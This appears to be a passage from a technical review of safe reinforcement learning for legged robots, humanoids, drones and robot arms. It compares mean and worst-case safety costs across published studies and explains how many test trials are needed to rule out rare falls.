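| Humanoid crawling | Body and head at most 0.2 m high | PPO | Kept to the height limit, unlike PPO |
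| Drone flight | At least 0.1 m from obstacles and the arena's edge | PPO with safety penalties | Low violation rate throughout training, similar reward |

The violation rate was the share of episodes with at least one violation, which is a better measure than mean cost for an owner who wants no violations at all. The paper reports the rates only as training curves, without stating the numbers. In the squatting task, the main advantage over a fixed penalty is that the engineer does not have to search for the right weight.

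The researchers then ran the policies on a real Unitree G1 and a small Crazyflie drone without further training. The drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena. They report these trials with pictures and videos but give no violation rates.

### Learning on the robot itself

Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, tried to limit expected damage at every update on a real PR2 robot arm. The arm had to swirl a cup without tipping it. They assumed that damage occurs only when the cup tilts too far, and that the worst possible damage is proportional to the arm's torque limit. If $p$ is the share of steps with too much tilt and $T$ is the torque limit, the constraint is

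$$p\,T\;\le\;D.$$

An arm that often tips the cup can therefore keep practicing, but only at low torque. Before each update, the program predicts how high $p$ could rise. Suppose the cup tilts too far in 20% of steps and 10% of the commands reach the torque limit. The program counts all of those commands as potentially unsafe under a higher limit and adds about 13 percentage points for the change in policy. The predicted $p$ is then 43%, and with $D=1.3$ the arm may use about 3 newton-meters of torque.

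In three runs on the real arm, the measured value of $pT$ stayed below $D$. The method should start with a torque limit below $D$, so that the constraint holds even if every step is unsafe. But friction in the arm required a starting limit of 1.8 newton-meters, so $pT$ would have exceeded $D$ in the first batch if the cup had tilted too far in more than 72% of steps. Each update also relied on only five episodes, and in simulation $pT$ sometimes exceeded $D$ with batches of that size but not with larger ones.

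Held and colleagues also filled the cup with almonds and counted how many fell out. Over about eight minutes, the arm spilled 7.8 almonds on average with their method and 18.2 without torque limits. The count is more convincing than $pT$ because it measures harm directly. They did not test whether damage is proportional to the torque limit.

Ha and colleagues had no such check at each update. They stated their tilt limit for every time step but trained with a single multiplier on a sum. Their program updated the network twice per motor command, which would mean 1,000 updates in a 500-step episode. No single policy ran for a whole episode, so the training data could not give any one policy's mean cost.

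They did greatly reduce the work for people. The Minitaur learned forward and backward walking together, and a scheduler chose whichever direction led back toward the middle of the training area. A hand-designed routine stood the robot up after falls. Since each reset took over 12 seconds, the roughly 40 falls they counted in simulation would add at least 8 minutes to a real run, and 100 falls would add at least 20 minutes. They also smoothed the motor commands, because random exploration is jerky and wears out the motors.

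A more direct way to prevent falls is to take control away from the learning policy. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave a 12.7-kilogram Unitree A1 quadruped a separate recovery controller, which took over for one second whenever the robot tilted more than about 15 degrees, moved sideways too fast or left its permitted height range. The learning policy lost reward each time, so it learned to avoid those situations.

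| Robot and task | Training time | Falls on the robot | Manual resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitaur, flat ground | 1.5 hours per run | Not reported | 0, 0 and 2 in three runs |
| Minitaur, soft mattress | 5.5 hours | Not reported | 20 to 30 |
| Minitaur, doormat | 4.5 hours | Not reported | 20 to 30 |
| A1, energy-saving walk | 45 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| A1, walk with feet close together | 29 minutes | 0 | 0 |
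| A1, balancing on two legs | 28 minutes | Fewer than 5 | Not reported |

The manual resets on the mattress and doormat were needed largely because the training areas were smaller, so their count is a poor estimate of the number of falls.

The A1's record is the best evidence here that a legged robot can learn on hardware with few falls, but no theorem bounds the number of falls. Yang and colleagues prove a bound on task performance for a simplified linear model, and they acknowledge that the recovery controller can fail. Seventy-four minutes without a fall is also compatible with an average rate of one fall every 25 minutes. The protection limited the learned policy's control in the hardest task, where the recovery controller was still in charge about two thirds of the time at the end of training. To choose the takeover conditions, the researchers ran a random policy on the real robot, which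 risked falls before learning began.

### When training happens in simulation

If all the training takes place in a simulator, falls during training damage no hardware, so the owner needs a guarantee only for the final policy. A guarantee for every policy in the run can still be convenient, because the engineer can stop training at any update and expect a policy close to the limit.

But the simulator's expected cost is an average over simulated episodes, so it applies to the robot only if the simulated motions, disturbances and starting positions occur about as often in reality. The quadruped Raibo had lower average costs for joint angle and joint speed outdoors than in simulation, but twice the cost for joint torque. Held and colleagues tested a larger mismatch by moving a policy to a simulated arm with masses and damping 10 to 100 times smaller. The policy often broke the tilt rule until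 it adapted.

Engineers usually prepare for such differences by varying the simulator. Mestres and colleagues trained their humanoid with random pushes, varied floor friction, sensor errors and errors in its estimated center of mass. This makes a policy more robust, but the expected cost then also averages over the simulated conditions. Low costs on floors with good grip can offset high costs on slippery ones, as the smooth floor offset the gravel in the earlier example.

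The engineer can avoid this by applying the budget to each version of the simulator separately, as Vignola and colleagues do with their random models. Their race-car comparison supports the idea. But the worst version then determines how cautiously the robot moves everywhere, including on good floors.

The distribution of costs can also change while the mean stays the same. A robot that behaves like policy A in simulation may behave like policy B on a real floor, and an engineer who compared only their mean costs would find no difference.

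## Costs in the worst episodes, and how many trials it takes to see them

An engineer who records the total cost of every test episode, not just the mean, can tell policy A from policy B in under an hour of testing. Few studies publish these per-episode totals. In October 2026, Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms in simulation and measured the cost of their worst episodes.

### The worst tenth of navigation episodes

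In Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tasks, a small robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box without entering hazards. Each episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the cost budget is 25. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes, each with a new random layout, and averaged the ten highest-cost episodes to get the CVaR for the worst 10%. FOCOPS and the other four algorithms all train against a limit on mean cost.

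| Task | Algorithm | Mean cost | Cost of the worst 10% | Worst 10% as a multiple of the budget | Reward | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 47 | 110 | 4.4 | 25.7 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 48 | 116 | 4.6 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 52 | 134 | 5.4 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 19 | 139 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 55 | 229 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 4 |
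| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 86 | 246 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 3 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 79 | 353 | 14.1 | 5.2 | 2 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 87 | 350 | 14.0 | 7.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 51 | 455 | 18.2 | 0.0 | 1 |

Eight of the nine rows exceed the mean budget, with mean costs of 47 to 87, which is evidence that the budget is hard to meet. Only the CPO row, with a mean of 19, is evidence that a robot can meet the budget and still have terrible episodes. The ten worst episodes in every hundred produced 73% of CPO's total cost, and the other ninety averaged less than 6. CPO also earned far less reward than the best policies, so its robot was barely doing the task.

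The box-pushing task produced two similar cases. OQ-SAC, an algorithm that Tetteh and Fleming adapted for the study, had a mean cost of 20 and a worst-tenth cost of 204. Apart from rounding, the ratio between them is ten, the maximum possible, so nearly all of the cost came from a tenth of the episodes, as with policy B. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a worst-tenth cost of 76. Neither policy earned any reward.

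A single training run of OQ-SAC with one hazard produced a robot closer to one an owner might want to use. It earned a reward of 27.9 and stayed within budget in 90 of 100 episodes, while the other ten had an average cost of 40.9. Its mean cost over all 100 episodes could not have exceeded 27 and was probably well below 25. With two hazards, 94 of 100 episodes were within budget, but the other six must have averaged at least 177. The two-hazard policy would therefore rank higher by the number of episodes within budget, although the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes was nearly three times as high.

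### Stricter constraints on the same tasks

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four ways of tightening the constraint, in 38 training runs with one random seed each:

- **Feasibility gating (13 runs).** A neural network learns to predict whether a violation lies ahead. The policy pursues reward where the prediction is low and only tries to avoid violations elsewhere.
- **Remaining budget as an input (4 runs).** This follows *Sauté RL*.
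- **A multiplier driven by bad episodes (12 runs).** The Lagrange multiplier responds to the CVaR of the last ten training episodes, or to their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. The worst 10% of ten episodes is a single episode, so the CVaR version reacts to very little data.
- **Learned quantiles of future cost (9 runs).** The penalty on each action depends on the high end of its predicted cost.

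No setting brought the cost of the worst tenth of episodes down to 25. As the constraints became stricter, reward fell toward zero, but this cost stayed above about 130 on PointGoal1 and often rose. On PointButton1, the two methods based on CVaR left it between 200 and 420.

A robot can give up on its task and still incur such costs. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards lie where the robot has to go, which makes it hard to penalize danger without also penalizing progress. Their plots of cost over time for OQ-SAC also show violations accumulating over long stretches in the worst navigation episodes. A robot that has stopped pursuing the goal could produce this pattern by coming to rest inside a hazard and incurring a cost at every step. For a physical robot, standing in a puddle for 400 steps might be much less serious than colliding 400 times.

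### Speed limits that were easier to keep

The results were much better on four simulated running tasks, where each step above a speed limit has a cost of 1. OQ-SAC, which explores actions with uncertain but promising outcomes and penalizes predicted high costs, kept the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes within budget in every training run on HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper. On Walker2d it did so in four of five runs, and in the fifth that average reached 28.3. On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC earned a reward of 2,868 with no violations in testing. SAC-Lagrangian earned 3,255 there, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 597 steps above the speed limit.

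Some policies controlled costs in their worst episodes without being penalized specifically for those episodes. A version of OQ-SAC that penalized only mean predicted cost also passed on HalfCheetah and Hopper. Tetteh and Fleming trained ordinary Lagrangian policies with mean-cost targets of 10 or 5, then tested them against the budget of 25. SAC-Lagrangian passed on HalfCheetah with a target of 10, earning a reward of 1,693, and on Hopper with a target of 5. PPO-Lagrangian passed on Hopper with a target of 5 but failed on HalfCheetah with every target. These comparisons used one training run each.

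Lowering the target is an attractive remedy because it needs no new algorithm. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes can be at most ten times the overall mean, so any policy with a true mean of 2.5 or less is guaranteed to meet a limit of 25 on that average. Targets of 5 and 10 are too high to give this guarantee, so their success depended on the task.

Tetteh and Fleming propose that the worst episodes are controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In 200 test episodes on HalfCheetah, every episode was both, while on PointButton1 only 7% were safe. But in their data, the worst episodes were controlled in every running task and in none of the navigation tasks, so they cannot separate this explanation from other differences between the two kinds of task. For example, a runner can slow down at any moment, while a navigating robot faces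 a new arrangement of hazards in each episode. The cost in the running tasks also does not count falls, so success there is weak evidence that a lower target would prevent rare falls.

Most results come from three training runs, and each estimate of the worst tenth uses only ten episodes. Averaging over training runs can also hide a bad policy, which matters because an owner runs only one policy. PPO-Lagrangian's worst-tenth cost averaged 18 on Hopper and 15 on Ant, both within budget, but at least one of the three policies on each task exceeded the budget.

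### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot commands. Several recent studies train them with safety costs and report mostly averages.

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a Lagrangian method with an expected discounted limit to a simulated mobile robot that finds and picks up household objects. Every violation has a cost of 1, whether the robot gets stuck in a corner or knocks a knife off a table. Compared with the previous best method, mean cost per episode fell from 12.4 to 1.9 for finding objects, from 7.1 to 0.4 for picking them up and from 43.4 to 8.1 for doing both. The advertised 83.58% reduction is in the sum of the three costs, so it mostly reflects the combined task. The researchers also evaluated rare events and extreme failures, and reported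 that unsafe incidents became much less severe.

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, used a form of feasibility gating in five simulated environments and left tests on real robots to future work. On the combined task, they report a mean cost of 5.50 over 200 episodes, with a standard deviation of 0.58, compared with a mean of 8.98 for the *SafeVLA* method. The standard deviation is across three training runs, not across episodes. The success rate, which counts only episodes with no violations, was 49%, so the remaining episodes must have had an average cost of about 11. If some of those were also free of violations, the average for episodes with violations was higher.

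*SafeDojo* (2026) describes a robot arm that practices inside a video model, which predicts what the camera would see after each command. For its simulated tests, the paper reports both the share of episodes without a collision and the mean number of steps in contact with an obstacle, which together show how severe the collisions were. The arm avoided collisions in 64% of episodes when moving a bowl from a small dish to a plate, and in 70% when putting milk in a basket. But the mean contact time across all episodes was 26.9 steps for the bowl and 0.9 for the milk, so an episode with a collision averaged about 75 steps of contact in the bowl task and 3 in the milk task.

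*SafeDojo* also reports hardware tests in which Franka arms attempted five tasks ten times each, with a box in the way. They completed 38 of the 50 trials, 35 of them without touching the box, compared with 20 and 18 for a policy trained by the *SafeVLA* method. That is a clear improvement, but 35 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of contact-free completion from 55% to 82%. The published results do not include contacts during the 12 failed trials or how hard the arm hit the box.

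The training budget in *SafeDojo* applies to the highest predicted contact probabilities in imagined episodes. These averaged 0.101, below the limit of 0.2, but the paper states that this does not show that the deployed robot meets the original cost limit.

### Ten violations per second on a real humanoid

In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) measured violations on a real Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 joints. They trained its walking policy with *CaT*, which reduces future reward after a violation, so the experiment did not test an expected cost budget. It lasted about a minute at a commanded speed of zero, though the robot drifted instead of stepping in place.

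| Limit | Violations per second, real robot | Violations per second, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Joint torque | 8.97 | 3.14 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0 |
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 |
| Self-collision | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 3.14 |

The policy had been trained to stay within torque limits but not joint speed limits. The torque violations are more worrying than the speed violations because they were nearly three times as frequent on the robot as in simulation. Part of the reason may be that the real robot's mass differed from the manufacturer's description by more than 8 kilograms, which the researchers could correct only approximately in the robot model.

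Whether ten violations per second is a lot depends on what counts as one violation. The software checked the robot 400 times a second. If each violation means that one joint was over its torque limit at one check, the joints were over the limit about 0.12% of the time, far below the 2.5% that Kim and colleagues allowed in training their quadruped Raibo. The rates also do not measure how far the torque exceeded the limit, so they cannot be converted into gear wear.

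The researchers then added a filter that adjusts each command to keep the predicted motion within the limits. The better version reduced violations on the real robot to 0.80 per second, all of them in joint speed. Because of the risk to the hardware, they tested how long the robot stayed up in simulation only. In 200 simulated trials at a high commanded speed, the filter eliminated violations, but every trial still ended in a fall, typically after about 3 seconds.

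### What a clean test record can prove

Falls are easy to count, but ruling them out takes many trials. If a robot falls in one of every 1,000 episodes on average, the chance of seeing no falls in a 100-episode test is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%.

After $N$ episodes without a failure, an engineer can ask how high the failure probability $p$ could be before such a clean record became unlikely. With 5% as the threshold,

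$$(1-p)^N=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

By the "rule of three", 100 clean episodes show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3%. OQ-SAC's tests on HalfCheetah, for example, were clean. If 3% of episodes spent all 1,000 steps above the speed limit, the true average cost of the worst tenth would be 300, or 12 times the budget. Such behavior is unlikely on that task, but 100 episodes alone cannot exclude it.

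The next table assumes 22 seconds per trial, 10 for the walk and 12 for a reset as slow as the Minitaur's. The target of one fall in 20,000 walks is the 0.00005 probability of falling per walk from the survival calculation for 1,000 walks.

| Fall rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1.8 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 18 hours |
| 1 in 20,000 | about 60,000 | 15 days |
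| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 2.1 years |

These times assume testing day and night without repairs. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) add in *Physical AI* that real attempts use energy and often human effort, and that a failure can leave a robot unable to continue.

A robot also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One with a true rate of one fall in 40,000 walks, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 60,000 walks without a fall. For a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be about one in 570,000. If the robot falls once during the test, the engineer needs about 95,000 trials in total to support the same claim, which takes 24 days. The engineer should set the rule for extending the test before starting, because repeatedly adding trials until the result looks good makes the stated confidence wrong.

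Twenty robots working in parallel could finish 60,000 trials in about 18 hours. The result would apply to the average of those robots, and one badly assembled robot could be worse than that average.

Testing under difficult conditions can save more time. Suppose the robot falls only on wet floors, and 1% of its walks take place on them. A rate of one fall in 20,000 walks overall then equals one in 200 on wet floors, and ruling that out takes about 600 trials without a fall, or less than four hours. But this works only if the robot is safe on dry floors. Verifying that to the same standard would require the long test again, so the shortcut depends on knowing why the robot falls.

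### Measuring a mean and a tail

Estimating mean cost takes fewer trials unless most of the cost comes from rare accidents. If the cost per episode has standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean measured over $N$ episodes has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt N$. Measuring policy B's mean cost of 10 to within 2 units, with 95% confidence, takes about 860 episodes. Policy C has the same mean but needs about 96,000 episodes, because the sample has to contain nearly a hundred of its accidents.

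The engineer does not know $\sigma$ in advance, and a sample without accidents makes it look small. A cautious alternative uses only the fact that a walk can have between 0 and 500 unsafe steps. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the measured mean is more than $\epsilon$ too low is at most

$$e^{-2N\epsilon^2/500^2}.$$

With $\epsilon=5$, this chance falls to 5% after about 15,000 walks. If the robot averages 20 violations over that many walks, the engineer can state with 95% confidence that its true mean is within the budget of 25. The test takes just under four days. Far fewer walks might be enough if costs vary little, but the engineer would have to justify that assumption.

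CVaR needs more data than a mean because most episodes do not enter it. For the worst fraction $q$ of episodes, its standard error in a large sample is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2+(1-q)(\mathrm{CVaR}-\nu)^2}{qN}},$$

where $\nu$ is the cutoff for the worst episodes and $s$ is the standard deviation of cost among them. Suppose the true CVaR for the worst 10% is 139, as measured for CPO, the cutoff is 50, and $s$ is 89. With 100 episodes, the standard error is about 39, so a test could easily give 80 or 200. Measuring this CVaR to within 10 units would take about 5,800 episodes, or 35 hours on a real robot at 22 seconds each.

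The formula is misleading when accidents are rare. Policy C has a true CVaR of 100 for its worst 10% of episodes, but a test of 100 episodes gives an estimate of 0 about 90% of the time and at least 1,000 the rest of the time, never close to 100. No calculation on the recorded costs can fix this, because they usually include no accidents.

### When the policy changes

All these calculations assume one fixed policy. If a laboratory updates the policy every week, a 15-day test will never finish on one version.

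Old results may not remain valid even after a small update. Suppose the new policy gives a different command on only one step in a million. The chance of any difference during a 500-step walk is then at most 0.0005. That limit is ten times the fall probability that the engineer was trying to rule out, and the differences might occur exactly when the robot is off balance. Most updates change the command slightly at nearly every step, so this argument gives no useful bound for them.

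Another approach is to reuse old episodes but give more weight to those that the new policy is more likely to produce. The weights multiply over the steps of an episode, so they soon become very uneven. Suppose the old policy chose commands for one motor with some random spread, and the new policy shifts each command by a tenth of that spread. After 500 steps, 60,000 old episodes give only about as much information as 400 new ones. If 12 motors shift by that much, the old episodes are practically useless. The method also fails for policies that always give the same command in the same state, as in the tests by Tetteh and Fleming, because the old policy would never have given the new commands.

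The engineer can still use old data to choose tests, by starting the new policy from the states that led to the worst old episodes and checking that it does no worse there. This can reveal a new fault quickly, but it does not establish the new policy's fall rate. The practical solution is to freeze the software before the long test and treat every later update as a new policy. Wear or a replaced motor can also make the old results less relevant, even if the policy hasn't changed.

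### What a useful test report contains

Suppose a laboratory tests the walking robot in 2,000 walks. A useful report might look like this:

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Conditions | One robot, one fixed policy, flat laboratory floor, no random variation in commands |
| Cost | 1 for each of up to 500 steps beyond the tilt limit |
| Discount | None in the reported costs, 0.99 in training |
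| Trials | 2,000 walks, 5.5 hours in total |
| Mean cost | 20, with a margin of 1.5 either way |
| Distribution | Median 11, 90th percentile 38, worst 10% average 85 |
| Worst episode | 410 steps, with video and motor data |
| Falls | 3, or 0.5 per hour, with a 95% upper limit of 1.4 per hour |
| Damage | One cracked foot cover |
| Task | 97% of walks covered the full distance |

The mean is within the budget of 25, but the other rows matter more to someone deciding whether to buy the robot. Falls per hour allow comparison with a robot whose trials last a minute instead of ten seconds. A fall rate of 1% per ten-second walk equals 3.6 falls per hour. The recording of the worst episode can show whether the robot stumbled for eight seconds or lay against a wall.

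The report should include task completion because a robot can reduce its cost by giving up. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of choosing actions in one simulated search for an apple. The method with the lowest cost, 3, ended early. Another reached the apple with a cost of 11, and the third failed with a cost of 23.

A single success rate can also hide unsafe behavior. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark for instruction-following robots, separates successes and failures by whether anything unsafe happened during the episode. Unsafe successes made up 6% to 12% of episodes, depending on the model. Among failures, 29% were unsafe for one model and 54% for another.

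The simplest addition would be a file listing each episode's cost, length, outcome and starting conditions. For 2,000 walks, this file would be smaller than a typical photograph. An owner with a different budget could then calculate how often the robot exceeded that budget, and an engineer could recalculate the cost of the worst 1% without running the robot again.
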